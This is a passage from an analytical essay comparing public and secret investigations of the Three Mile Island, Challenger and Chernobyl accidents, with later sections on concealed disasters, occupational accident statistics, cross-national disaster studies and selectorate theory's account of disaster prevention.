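Gorbachev told the same meeting that "the political damage is great", according to notes published by Cal State LA. Twenty years later he called the accident a "historic turning point" that had opened the way to much freer expression. Some of what followed the accident supports this view. Liquidators wrote to *Pravda*, the Party's newspaper, about their poor medical care. In 1988 the physicist Andrei Sakharov protested to Gorbachev about the obstruction of an engineer's book on the accident. In 1989 liquidators in Ukraine tried to found an independent union.

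Gorbachev had reason to emphasise Chernobyl, because doing so drew attention away from his own economic and political decisions. He had begun to promote openness before the accident, and falling oil revenue, shortages and national movements would have threatened the Soviet Union even without it. The Kyshtym accident did Soviet leaders no comparable harm, since most citizens never heard of it. Chernobyl damaged the leadership largely because Gorbachev allowed people to discuss it.

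The accident also did little immediate harm to the politicians responsible for the region. Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, the Ukrainian party leader at the time of the parade, kept his post until September 1989. The accident had a stronger effect on nuclear policy. In August 1990 Ukraine's parliament halted the opening of new reactors for five years, although the CIA had predicted that antinuclear opinion would have only a weak influence on Soviet plans.

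## Public commissions and Soviet internal inquiries, 1979 to 1993

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, and a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April. The United States and the Soviet Union each investigated a disaster whose cause some of their own engineers had known for years. The American commission reported in June, and that evening The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, a national television programme, gave its whole broadcast to the findings. The Soviet commission reported in July to a closed meeting of the Politburo. In August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts an account that left out one of the reactor's worst faults.

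### The Kemeny Commission on Three Mile Island

President Jimmy Carter appointed the commission on Three Mile Island on 11 April 1979, two weeks after the accident, and gave it six months. Its chairman, John Kemeny, was president of Dartmouth College. The other 11 members included the governor of Arizona, an industrialist from Texas Instruments, a journalism professor and a sociologist. In *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, Kemeny (1979) recalled that their opinions on nuclear power ranged from strongly in favor to strongly opposed.

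At first the Kemeny Commission could not compel anyone to testify. Congress then passed a law letting it take evidence under oath and subpoena witnesses and documents, which Carter signed on 23 May. Its *Commission Operations and Methodology* lists 12 days of public hearings, more than 150 depositions and a staff of over 60. Many of the staff were on loan from government agencies, including NASA and the Department of Energy, so the inquiry was not wholly separate from the state. But neither the plant's owner nor the NRC ran it, and separate teams investigated each of them.

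The Kemeny Commission was free to blame the government's own regulator, the NRC. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes the NRC as so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given overall safety its main attention. In one example from the report, the NRC labelled a problem "generic" when it affected several plants, and could then finish licensing any one of them without solving the problem.

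Carter received the report on 30 October. The next day commissioners answered questions at a joint hearing of two congressional subcommittees. The record of that hearing, the U.S. Congress's *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident* (1979), also contains a statement by six commissioners and individual statements by five, so readers could see where members differed. The commission wanted a new agency with safety as its first legal duty. Carter published a response to the recommendations but kept the NRC, which later made many of the practical reforms in training and reporting.

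The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought the commission had been too lenient with the nuclear industry. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny’s Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, he complained that the members had written carefully to avoid clear answers, and pointed out that the industry was relieved. Any report that 12 people with such different views could sign was likely to avoid the largest question, whether to go on building reactors. The commission did, however, criticize the NRC clearly.

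### How outsiders and leaks pushed the Rogers Commission

After the Challenger accident, NASA began by investigating itself. Within an hour, a senior shuttle official, Jesse Moore, was assembling a panel that included the director of the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. *Voyage Into History* (Harwood, 1986) describes how little NASA told the public. By the end of the second day, its managers had good reason to think a booster had failed but did not tell reporters. When NASA released film of a flame on the side of the booster, its press officers could call it only an "anomalous plume".

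President Ronald Reagan took the main inquiry away from NASA on 3 February by appointing a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, with 120 days to report. Several of its 13 members had ties to the space programme. The astronaut Sally Ride still worked for NASA, another member advised it on engines, and a third was a senior executive at a large space contractor. Richard Feynman had no such ties, and he thought this left him freer than his colleagues to say what he found (Feynman 1987).

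Before the first meeting, Feynman had asked engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to brief him, and they had told him about scorched O-rings. At the opening public hearing, NASA officials told the commission only a small part of what he had already heard. When he asked to start work, Rogers told him to wait five days for an official visit to Florida. NASA's acting head, a former student of Feynman's, offered him private briefings instead. Rogers objected, but gave way after Feynman persisted. At the briefing, Feynman noticed that NASA had called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical" and had concluded, on the same page of its recommendations, that it was safe to keep flying.

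On 9 February *The New York Times* published leaked internal NASA memos about years of trouble with the joints. Rogers, displeased that a newspaper had documents his commission did not, called a closed hearing for the next day. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, told the hearing that everyone had finally agreed the cold was no problem. But Allan McDonald, a Thiokol engineer who had come on his own initiative, described how his colleagues had argued against the launch. The commission's executive director later called this hearing the turning point.

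At the public hearing on 11 February, Feynman put a clamped piece of O-ring rubber in iced water and showed that it did not spring back. General Donald Kutyna, another member, had given him the idea by asking what cold does to rubber. Within days Rogers announced that the decision to launch might have been flawed, and he asked NASA to remove everyone who had taken part in that decision from its internal investigation.

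Feynman puts himself at the centre of this story, which can make Rogers look worse than he was. Rogers was worried about leaks and rival inquiries in Congress, and he later defended Feynman's independent investigating to a senator. But Harwood separately reports, as Feynman does, that NASA had not volunteered the most important documents. If employees had not leaked papers and McDonald had stayed away, the commission, with its cautious chairman and several insiders, might have taken much longer to learn of the argument on the night before the launch.

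The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident interviewed more than 160 people and examined some 6,300 documents. It relied on more than 1,300 NASA employees in this work because few others understood the shuttle. It published transcripts of its hearings, including closed ones. Congress was also criticized, including by some of its own members. At congressional hearings on the findings, members were told that Congress had been "too shy in finding fault with NASA".

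### The Politburo hears about the design

Soviet leaders formed a government commission on the morning of the Chernobyl accident, led by Boris Shcherbina, a deputy head of the Soviet government. The investigators had the plant's recordings, its staff and the country's best reactor physicists. One participant, Alexander Meshkov, was first deputy head of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which had designed the reactor. At the Politburo meeting on 3 July, Gorbachev accused Meshkov of trying "to conceal obvious facts" during the investigation.

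| | Kemeny Commission | Rogers Commission | Soviet government commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | the president | the president | the Soviet leadership |
| Members | outsiders with opposed views | outsiders and people with ties to NASA | officials and experts, including the designers' ministry |
| Access to evidence | subpoenas from the seventh week | NASA's files and staff, helped by leaks | plant records and staff |
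| Hearings | 12 days in public | public and closed | closed |
| Time to report | about six and a half months | about four months | about ten weeks |
| Blamed | the company, its suppliers and the regulator | the joint and NASA's decision-making | operators first, then ministries and designers |
| Full findings public | at once | at once | not before the Soviet Union collapsed |

The Soviet commission was faster than either American one, and it criticized the reactor. According to the record published by the National Security Archive, Shcherbina told the Politburo that the void coefficient was twice as high as the designers had projected and that the control rods could speed up the reaction as they entered the core. A group of experts had warned that the RBMK would be "ostracized" after an international inspection. Shcherbina proposed to stop building new stations of this type but to finish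 six units already under construction.

He still ranked the operators' mistakes first, and the discussion showed partly why they had been complacent. The director, Viktor Bryukhanov, received double salary for meeting the electricity quota, and other staff's pay also depended on output. Bryukhanov told the meeting that he had never known why there was a limit of 15 rods. According to Chernyaev's notes, Gennady Shasharin, a deputy energy minister, admitted that he had known the reactor was unreliable, but added that "you will not find it in the papers" because powerful scientists and the designers' ministry had resisted.

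Gorbachev claimed that the Party's leaders could have prevented the accident if they had received correct and timely information, which was a convenient belief for a leader. The same notes show him dismissing as "not serious" a suggestion that the older RBMKs would have to close. About 40% of Soviet nuclear stations used that type at the time. He was willing to hear about the danger and pay for modifications, but not to lose so much electricity.

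### The version presented in Vienna

The energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, warned at the meeting that foreign specialists seemed to have modelled the accident already. "So what should we do now--present lies to the IAEA?" he asked. Gorbachev thought secrecy would harm the Soviet Union and wanted to inform the agency honestly, but he told his colleagues not to rush to publish anything about the meeting itself. That month the news agency Tass announced that the Politburo had blamed the accident on "a series of gross breaches" of the operating rules by the station's workers, according to NZPA-Reuter's *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*.

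On 25 August Valery Legasov, a chemist from the Kurchatov Institute, opened the Soviet presentation in Vienna before about 500 experts from more than 50 countries. British diplomats called the talks "serious and well-prepared", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Chernobyl* (2017). The Soviet delegation was remarkably open in some ways. Its report described the positive void coefficient, which the Los Angeles Times treated as a significant admission in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

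But the Soviet experts did not tell the meeting about the control rods, although Shcherbina had told the Politburo seven weeks earlier. *Information on the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station*, the published version of the Soviet report, lists the Kurchatov Institute and the reactor's design institute among the organisations that supplied the material. Both had reason to protect the RBMK. Nikolai Steinberg told NEI Magazine that he could only assume the designers' ministry had persuaded the government to withhold the true causes. If he is right, the ministry prevailed over Gorbachev's wish for honesty. Alternatively, the Politburo may have seen the text and let it pass.

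INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group, published its report on the Chernobyl accident, INSAG-1, in September 1986. The group found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to develop alternatives. It had little means of checking that explanation because it could not compare the operators' alleged violations with the plant's actual rules. Muellner (2019), in *Three Decades after Chernobyl*, quotes the group's conclusion that "a remarkable range of human errors", combined with features of the reactor, had caused the accident. INSAG did warn that it would be surprising if a report produced so quickly proved correct in every detail.

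Foreign analysts then found the missing fault by calculation. The Soviet data showed that just before the explosion, most of the power came from the top and bottom of the core, where the fuel was less used and the void coefficient therefore smaller. With these smaller values, some analysts could not reproduce a surge as violent as the one the Soviet experts had described. They concluded that something else had added reactivity, and identified the control rods as the source. Soviet experts first acknowledged this effect of the rods at another conference in Vienna, in the autumn of 1987.

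By then a Soviet court had convicted members of the plant's staff in a trial held in the town of Chernobyl from 7 to 30 July 1987. Bryukhanov, the chief engineer Nikolai Fomin and his deputy Anatoly Dyatlov each received ten years in a labour camp. Two other managers and a safety inspector received shorter terms. None of the RBMK's designers was tried. At the Politburo meeting, Gorbachev had proposed a reprimand and dismissal for Ivan Yemelyanov, a deputy head of the design institute.

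### Steinberg's inquiry and INSAG's second verdict

The revision began inside the Soviet nuclear regulator, which had recruited several engineers from the clean-up. In 1989 Steinberg told its chairman, Vadim Malyshev, that he and his colleagues had evidence against the Vienna account. One of their inspectors had independently blamed the design. They also noticed that the government was spending heavily to modify a reactor whose failure had been blamed on its operators. Malyshev warned that an inquiry could have serious political consequences, but he set up a six-member commission in February 1990.

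Steinberg's commission had no subpoena power and depended on sympathetic officials, in a country that was already becoming freer. The design institute and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the recorded data. The deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court then let the commission use the evidence from the criminal investigation, which was kept in a separate room because it was radioactive. Georgy Kopchinsky, an official at the Council of Ministers, quietly telephoned managers and asked them not to obstruct the work.

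A second group, chaired by Armen Abagyan of the energy ministry's research institute, wrote its own report, which the design institute and the Kurchatov Institute both signed. Steinberg says that it did not differ in principle from his, and Muellner reads both reports as finding that the rods' design triggered the accident. The two institutes' agreement is stronger evidence than Steinberg's conclusions alone, because they were responsible for the reactor and he had once managed the plant's engineers. Even so, staff at both institutes went on publishing articles that accused the operators.

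INSAG used both reports for its second verdict, INSAG-7, which the IAEA published in November 1992. It withdrew or weakened most of the charges against the operators:

| Charge in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| They disabled the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this, and had done so |
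| They blocked the automatic shutdown for a loss of both turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor a little sooner |
| They disabled the shutdown for low water in the steam separators | They left one setting unchanged, but a second level of protection kept working |
| They ran all eight main pumps | No document forbade this, though the flow through some pumps was too high |
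| They kept too few control rods in the core | True, but more dangerous than INSAG had understood in 1986 |

The supposed 700-megawatt limit came from remarks by Soviet experts in the week after the Vienna meeting. Shcherbina had told the Politburo in July that this limit had "now" been established, so it was a response to the accident. The experts may have described the new rule and been misunderstood, but as a result the crew were accused of breaking a rule that did not exist when they ran the test.

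Another of these mistakes dated from the secret inquiry. Shcherbina had also told the Politburo that disconnecting the emergency cooling was "categorically prohibited". The Soviet leaders therefore heard a more accurate account of the control rods than the foreigners did, but a wrong account of what the operators were allowed to do.

Feynman came across a minor American case of the same error. A manager at the Kennedy Space Center complained that workers had ignored their manual when they squeezed a booster segment back into shape. Feynman talked to the workers, read the manual and found that they had followed it exactly. They had tightened a nut as instructed, and whoever wrote the manual had apparently not realised that this would push the pressure past the limit.

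INSAG still blamed the Chernobyl crew for several faults, and called their improvised changes to the test the most reprehensible. It pointed out that with nearly all the control rods withdrawn, even well-designed rods could not have shut the reactor down quickly. It also criticised the crew for running the reactor with its cooling water so close to boiling, and for leaving the emergency cooling off much longer than the test required.

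Many of these errors probably reflected how Soviet plants worked rather than an unusually bad crew. Steinberg's commission cited psychological studies that found Chernobyl's staff no better or worse than those at other Soviet nuclear stations. If a typical crew could destroy the reactor, replacing the crew would not have made the other RBMKs safe.

### What the Soviet Union changed without a public inquiry

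The best defence of the Soviet inquiry is that it found the main technical causes and led to repairs. Specialists at the Kurchatov Institute had identified the rod effect by June 1986, and Steinberg credits experts inside the designers' ministry with most of the important research on the accident. Repairs began within weeks, long before any honest public account appeared.

Besides adding absorbers, enriching the fuel and speeding up the shutdown, Soviet engineers told INSAG that they had made these changes:

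- They raised the rod margin to between 43 and 48, from a minimum of 15, and displayed it as a number in the control room.
- They replaced the rods with ones that had longer absorbing sections and left no column of water below.
- They required two keys to bypass the emergency protection and banned steady operation below 700 megawatts.

The new emergency rods were meant to remove more than 2β of reactivity, enough to offset a complete loss of cooling water. Before the accident such a loss could add 4β to 5β, so if the figures are right, the absorbers and richer fuel must have cut the effect by at least half. INSAG was careful to write that it had "been told" of the changes. It also warned that operators would lose the benefit of the richer fuel if they used it to save money by keeping each load in the core longer.

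These repairs reduced output. Shcherbina warned the Politburo that they would worsen the reactors' economic results, but it went ahead with them anyway. Engineers had known of the most important remedies since the 1970s, and the leaders still answered to the same small group of people. But the explosion had made the danger impossible for them to ignore, and their decision to go ahead with the repairs fits poorly with the idea that they placed no value on safety.

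The repairs left a weak point. Steinberg says that the enclosure around a modern RBMK core is supposed to withstand nine channels breaking at once, but that nobody has tested this in an experiment.

### What publication adds when engineers already know

The first benefit of publication was that people outside the responsible organisations could check the account. The Kurchatov Institute's specialists could not have learned much about the control rods from it. Foreign analysts worked out the rod effect from incomplete and partly misleading Soviet data, and within about a year Soviet experts had to acknowledge it. The false charges against the operators lasted longer because foreigners did not have the plant's rulebook.

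Internal review had also failed before the accident. In December 1984 a Soviet council on nuclear power approved measures to bring existing RBMKs partly into line with safety rules. The expert commissions that drafted the measures ignored some of the features that later contributed to the explosion. Physicists had found the rod effect at two plants a year earlier. Outside experts might also have missed it, but they would have had no stake in defending the reactor.

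Publicity can make witnesses less frank, so a good public inquiry still needs some private conversations. When Feynman asked a thermometer's manufacturer about strange readings from the Challenger launch pad, its staff stopped talking because they feared blame. They explained the errors only after he told them that NASA had not followed the instructions. He also got clearer answers from NASA's engine specialists by having each write down a probability of failure. Three engineers wrote about 1 in 200, while their manager avoided giving a number and then told Feynman he was 100% confident.

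The British government kept Penney's full report on Windscale secret for thirty years, and NASA's loss of Columbia showed that a public inquiry does not guarantee lasting reform. But Kemeny and Rogers, unlike Shcherbina, could criticise their government's own agencies in documents that anyone could later use against those agencies. The Politburo's members criticised the Soviet regulator harshly in July 1986, but no citizen could ask afterwards whether they had corrected it. Much of the Soviet record became available only because Alla Yaroshinskaya copied secret protocols in December 1991, when the state was collapsing. She used a newspaper's photocopier and kept one of the originals, leaving its copy in her office safe.

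The first explanation also had time to spread because of the delay. The American NRC had finished its analysis of Chernobyl by 1987, five years before INSAG-7. Muellner found that much of the later literature, including a 2002 OECD report, still followed the 1986 account. A foreign engineer who relied on that account would have learned to worry much more about reckless operators than about a shutdown system that could speed up the reaction.

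## The wider accident record and the problem of counting it

Famous cases are a biased sample, because a state that hides its accidents has fewer famous ones. After 1986 Soviet officials acknowledged several old disasters, including Bondarenko's death, the Kyshtym explosion and the R-16 fire. These admissions showed that the earlier public record was incomplete, but not how much was missing. To compare safety under different governments, researchers need accident rates that include ordinary deaths at work and lesser accidents, counted the same way in every country.

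### Two concealed disasters and two dams in democracies

Gorbachev's openness did not extend to biological weapons. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors were still defending that account in the United States. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been on the likely day of the release, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning such weapons, so it had diplomatic reasons to lie as well as domestic ones.

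China concealed a much larger disaster. In August 1975 a typhoon overwhelmed the Banqiao dam in Henan province, and dozens of other dams failed in the same flood. Official figures say about 26,000 people drowned. Other estimates, some including later deaths from hunger and disease, run as high as 230,000. The hydrologist Chen Xing had criticised the region's dam building in the 1950s, partly because the dams had too few gates to release floodwater, and he lost his post. The government did not declassify the records until 2005.

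Democracies also ignored warnings about dams. At Vajont in northern Italy, engineers knew that a mountainside above the reservoir was moving, but thought they could control it by adjusting the water level. On 9 October 1963, about 260 million cubic metres of rock slid into the water and sent a wave over the dam that killed about 2,000 people. The journalist Tina Merlin had earlier reported the danger. Prosecutors tried her for spreading false and alarming news, but the court acquitted her.

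In August 1979 the Machchhu dam in the Indian state of Gujarat collapsed when a flood reached about three times the flow its designers had allowed for. Estimates of the deaths range from 1,800 to 25,000. The state government appointed a judicial inquiry, then closed it down before it could report.

The dam failures therefore suggest that democracies neglect warnings too, and India's death toll is about as uncertain as China's. The clearest difference is how soon outsiders learned of the disasters. Newspapers reported Vajont and Machchhu within days, while most people outside Henan did not learn about Banqiao for decades. Engineers elsewhere in China had good reason to want details of the Banqiao failure, since they were responsible for thousands of other dams.

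### Deaths at work in Russia and the West

Dudarev, Karnachev and Odland (2013), in *Occupational accidents in Russia and the Russian Arctic*, put Russia's official rate of fatal accidents at work between 10 and 20 per 100,000 workers for most of the period from 1980 to 2010. The rate halved between 1975 and 2010, when it was 9.4, which implies roughly 19 in 1975. Their comparison with Western countries is for 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed:

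| Country | Deaths at work per 100,000 employed, 2001 |
|---|---|
| Russia | 11.0 |
| Canada | 6.4 |
| United States | 5.2 |
| Denmark | 3.4 |
| Norway | 3.2 |
| Finland | 2.9 |
| Sweden | 1.9 |
| Iceland | 1.7 |

The implied Soviet figure for 1975 is nearly four times the American rate of 2001, but this comparison exaggerates the gap in 1975 because American workplaces were more dangerous then than in 2001. Rates also differ widely among democracies. Canada's was more than three times Sweden's, and some of that difference must come from the kinds of work people do, since mining and logging are dangerous anywhere.

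The difference in coal mining is much larger. From 1991 to 2009, Russian mines averaged 54 deaths per 100 million tonnes of coal, against 3.46 in the United States, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1. Deaths per tonne depend on both the danger to each miner and the number of miners needed to produce a tonne. If a Russian miner produced a fifth as much coal as an American one, the risk per miner would be only about three times as high. American companies dig much of their coal from open pits with large machines. Open-pit mining needs few workers and avoids the gas explosions of deep mines. Much of the difference in deaths per tonne may therefore come from geology and equipment.

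The Russian figures are also an imperfect guide to Soviet conditions because private owners took over many mines and factories after 1991 and state supervision weakened. By 2006 Russia had about one labour inspector for every 1,000 employers, so most could expect a visit no more than once in ten years. Dudarev and colleagues think that safety deteriorated badly in the two decades after 1991. If so, the post-Soviet death rates may make Soviet mines look worse than they were.

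Concealment lowers the number of recorded accidents. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Russian part of the Soviet Union recorded 600,000 to 800,000 accidents at work a year. In 2003 and 2004 the annual total was about 100,000. Production had fallen by about 40%, which explains part of the drop, but Dudarev and colleagues attribute most of it to employers hiding accidents. Employers appointed the commissions that investigated accidents, and some obtained medical reports that recorded electrocutions as heart attacks.

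Russia's official figures suggest that employers left most injuries out of their reports. In 2004 Russia reported about 88,000 accidents and 3,300 deaths, or one death for every 27 accidents. In Germany and Finland, about one in every 1,000 to 1,200 reported accidents is fatal, and Russian accidents are unlikely to be 40 times as deadly as German ones. Deaths are harder to hide, but the count of deaths is unreliable too. Inspectors were finding 250 to 300 concealed deaths a year, about a tenth of the official total, and for the Murmansk region in 2008 one official source gave 30 deaths and another 25.

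Employers hid more accidents after the press became freer than they had under Soviet rule. A private employer could save money on compensation by hiding an accident, whereas a Soviet factory manager reported to the ministry that owned the factory. Weak inspection, as well as censorship, can therefore keep ordinary accidents secret.

### Corruption, income and markets in cross-national studies

Several researchers have looked for patterns across many countries, often using EM-DAT, a disaster database at the University of Louvain in Belgium. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues explain in *EM-DAT* that the database includes an event if at least ten people died, at least 100 were affected, or the government declared an emergency or asked for international help. About a third of its more than 26,000 disasters are technological. Transport accidents are the most common type, so a study of "technological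 disasters" is largely about buses, ferries and aircraft, with only a few events like Bhopal.

Yamamura (2011), in *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, used data on 98 countries to test whether corruption makes technological disasters more common. Officials who take bribes may sell licences to unqualified pilots and drivers, or spend public money on new construction instead of maintenance because construction offers more bribes. The main model covers 86 countries from 1984 to 2008 and relates each country's yearly number of disasters to a corruption score from 0 to 6, where a higher score means less corruption. It controls for income, population, trade, the size of government and industry, permanent differences between countries, and changes common to all countries in a given year.

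One point less corruption went with about 9% fewer disasters (e^(−0.09) ≈ 0.91). With the World Bank's corruption score and 92 countries, the figure was about 20%. Yamamura also tried to isolate the effect of corruption by predicting corruption from countries' legal traditions and share of Catholics. The resulting estimates were seven to ten times as large as in a comparable model, which would mean that one point less corruption prevents more than three-quarters of disasters. This is hard to believe, because legal traditions can affect safety in other ways, such as through compensation rules, and the method would wrongly count those as effects of corruption.

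The smaller estimates are more credible, and underreporting probably does not explain them. Corrupt governments are likely to hide more disasters, so complete records would, if anything, strengthen the association with corruption. But corruption is distinct from the form of government. India is a democracy with considerable corruption, and Singapore has very little corruption although the same party has ruled since 1959.

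In *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, Tselios and Tompkins studied whether a country had at least one disaster in a given year, using data on 224 countries from 1960 to 2016 and comparing each country only with itself at other times. Countries became less likely to have a disaster as they grew richer, though the effect was weaker for technological disasters than for natural ones. Technological disasters became more likely as population density rose and less likely as investment and productivity rose. Whether the left or the right governed made no difference.

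Tselios and Tompkins found very weak evidence that countries were more likely to record a disaster when citizens had more say and officials were less corrupt. This was unexpected, and roughly the opposite of Yamamura's result. They suspect poor data on governance, but a freer press may also report disasters that would once have gone unnoticed. Their method also excludes countries that record a disaster every year or never do, because it can only explain changes within a country. This leaves out some of the largest countries, where an answer would be most useful.

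Countries with pro-market policies also have more recorded disasters. *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters* (Blanton and Peksen, 2018) studied 127 countries from 1981 to 2011 and found that major industrial disasters were more common where governments had regulated business lightly and opened the economy. *Dying for Globalization?* (Blanton and Peksen, 2017) covered 137 countries from 1971 to 2012 and found that policies such as removing trade barriers mattered more than the trade and investment themselves.

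These results count against the idea that state ownership is the main danger, and they fit what happened to Russian inspection after 1991. But countries that open their economies to foreign companies usually also admit foreign journalists and insurers, who report accidents, so better counting may explain part of the association. And Yamamura found fewer disasters in countries that traded more. None of these studies isolates the difference between Soviet-type states and democracies, and the most consistent finding is that poor countries have more disasters.

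### Nuclear events before and after Chernobyl

Nuclear power allows a narrower comparison, because researchers know how many reactors each country ran. Wheatley and colleagues collected 174 accidents and incidents between 1946 and 2014 and estimated how often events costing at least $20 million occurred. Their fitted rate was about 9.8 per 1,000 reactor-years just before Chernobyl and 4.1 just after it, a fall of nearly 60%. They found no statistically significant trend within either period.

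If reactor operators everywhere had learned from a widely discussed accident, we would expect a sudden improvement after it. Changes of government could not have caused that improvement in the many countries that had no such change. But the evidence for a sudden improvement is modest. Rose and Sweeting used another list of 99 events and fitted a smooth decline from 10 events per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. With a shorter list from *The Guardian*, they found no significant decline.

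Wheatley and colleagues also compared regions from 1980 to 2014:

| Region | Events | Reactor-years | Events per 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 31 | 4,212 | 7.4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1,154 | 4.3 |
| Asia | 13 | 3,713 | 3.5 |
| Western Europe | 12 | 4,813 | 2.5 |

The table's accident rate for North American reactors is almost twice the rate for Eastern European ones, but the researchers searched for English-language press reports, official filings and other documents, which favours finding American events. Eastern Europe's five events are also too few for a firm rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 10 per 1,000 reactor-years, which includes the rates of all the other regions.

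The number of known events also grows as researchers keep looking. An earlier version of the dataset had 102 events, and *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) lists 216. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*, which also includes possible precursors, has 1,250.

Even a complete count would be a poor measure of harm, because a single accident can cause most of the losses. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the total damage from all 174 events. The median cost of an event fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward, but the largest events became more extreme.

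### What equal accident counts can hide

Suppose that two states each record 36 accidents. The first reports 90% of its accidents and the second reports 40%. The true numbers are then

36 / 0.9 = 40 and 36 / 0.4 = 90

so the second state has 2.25 times as many accidents (0.9 / 0.4), although the records are identical. If it really had twice as many as the first, it would still appear slightly safer. The answer depends heavily on the assumed shares, which nobody knows. If the second state reported 60%, the ratio would be only 1.5, and if it reported 20%, it would be 4.5.

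Rose and Sweeting list 54 known accidents in 3,731 American reactor-years and two in 947 Russian ones, which makes the American rate about seven times as high. If the two countries' true rates were the same, Russia would have had about 14 accidents, and a Russian accident would have been only about 15% as likely to become known as an American one. That is possible, given how Soviet officials handled the Leningrad accident in 1975, but the figures alone cannot show whether Russia hid accidents or had fewer. American reporting was extensive. Between 1990 and 1992 the NRC received more than 6,600 reports of plants that had failed to operate as designed, 107 of them about significant events.

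EM-DAT has similar gaps. Its staff began recording disasters systematically only in 1988 and built the earlier entries mainly from the files of the US government's foreign disaster office. A Soviet accident in 1965 could enter the database only if someone outside the country had written about it. For events since 2000, the most frequent source is the news agency Agence France-Presse, and staff require two sources for each published entry. Delforge and colleagues acknowledge that countries with good monitoring or heavy international press coverage are better represented. Poor countries, notably in sub-Saharan Africa, are underrepresented, so democracies with few reporters and weak records can also look safer than they are.

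Statistical controls remove only part of this bias. Comparing a country with itself over time solves the problem if the country always reports the same share of its disasters, but not if that share changes along with the government. If a state reports 40% of 100 disasters under censorship and 90% of 80 after a free election, its recorded total rises from 40 to 72 while its true total falls by a fifth. A regression would then associate democracy with more disasters.

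### Covid-19 deaths as a test of official figures

The Covid-19 pandemic provided a rare chance to check official figures against a separate count. *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) compares the Covid-19 deaths that governments announced with excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the pre-pandemic norm. A government can keep its Covid-19 count low by defining a Covid-19 death narrowly, but a death still appears in the general death register whatever its recorded cause.

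The main sample covers 93 countries from March 2020 to December 2021. Autocracies seemed to have done better than democracies in the official death figures, but this advantage disappeared in the excess-death figures, which gave some evidence that they had done worse. After allowing for age, income, infections, vaccination, restrictions and the effectiveness of the administration, the gap between the two counts was 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month larger in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic ones. In a country of 50 million, that would be about 6,350 missing deaths a month.

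Some of the gap has innocent causes. Excess mortality includes people who died because hospitals were full, and a country that does little testing will miss Covid-19 deaths unintentionally. Neumayer and Plümper say they cannot prove intent in any country except Belarus, which they say clearly fabricated its figures. The difference was smaller in a wider sample of 158 countries. But for many of the added countries, the World Health Organization had to estimate total deaths with a model that used the official Covid-19 figures, so underreporting would have lowered both numbers and been harder to detect. Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths.

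This is good evidence that autocracies' official death counts deserve more suspicion than democracies', but it does not provide a number for correcting accident statistics. A factory explosion that kills 15 people is too small to show up in a national death register the way a pandemic does. Foreigners could detect Chernobyl because its fallout crossed borders, but a mine explosion leaves nothing for them to measure.

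## Coalition size as an explanation of disaster prevention, and its tests since 2003

Counts of industrial accidents are too unreliable to show whether leaders who answer to fewer people invest less in prevention. Natural disasters allow a better test because floods, storms and earthquakes are common and hard to hide, and scientists can measure their traces independently. Many such tests start from selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

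### Why coalition size should affect prevention

A leader stays in power as long as essential supporters expect to do better under that leader than under a rival. The cost of private goods, such as money, jobs and contracts, rises with the number of people who receive them, while a flood wall costs the same however many people live behind it. A leader with a hundred supporters can make each of them rich, but a leader with fifty million can give each only a small sum and gains more loyalty by spending the money on the wall.

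Members of a small coalition also have a reason to be wary of rivals to the leader. A challenger may promise them more, then replace them with trusted allies once in power. They would then lose their private goods, whereas a voter who backs a new government keeps most public goods. According to the Independent Institute's review of the book, autocrats stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders, and bad policies often help leaders survive.

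Most policies provide both public and private goods. Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, give the example of a disaster budget, which can pay for trained rescue workers and emergency supplies, or for inflated salaries and poor equipment bought from the leader's friends. The public gets some protection either way, so the theory predicts differences in how well governments spend as well as in how much.

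The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Suppose that preventing a certain kind of accident costs 100 million a year and cuts the yearly risk by 1 in 1,000. An accident would hit one person in ten and cost each victim 50,000. The average gain to each supporter is then

0.001 × 0.1 × 50,000 = 5

a year. The leader could instead divide the 100 million among the supporters. With 50 million of them, each would get 2, so prevention is the better way to please them. With 100,000, each would get 1,000, and the leader hands out the money. Prevention pays politically only if the coalition is larger than the cost divided by the gain per supporter, which here is 20 million people.

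| Cut in yearly risk | Gain per supporter | Coalition needed | 50 million supporters | 100,000 supporters | Gain to a population of 250 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 20 million | leader invests | leader does not | 1,250 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 200 million | leader does not | leader does not | 125 million |

If prevention cuts the risk by only 1 in 10,000, neither leader invests, although the whole population would gain more than the 100 million it costs. The theory therefore predicts that democracies will invest against rarer accidents than autocracies do, but will still neglect some that are worth preventing. Severe reactor accidents may well be rare enough for both to neglect.

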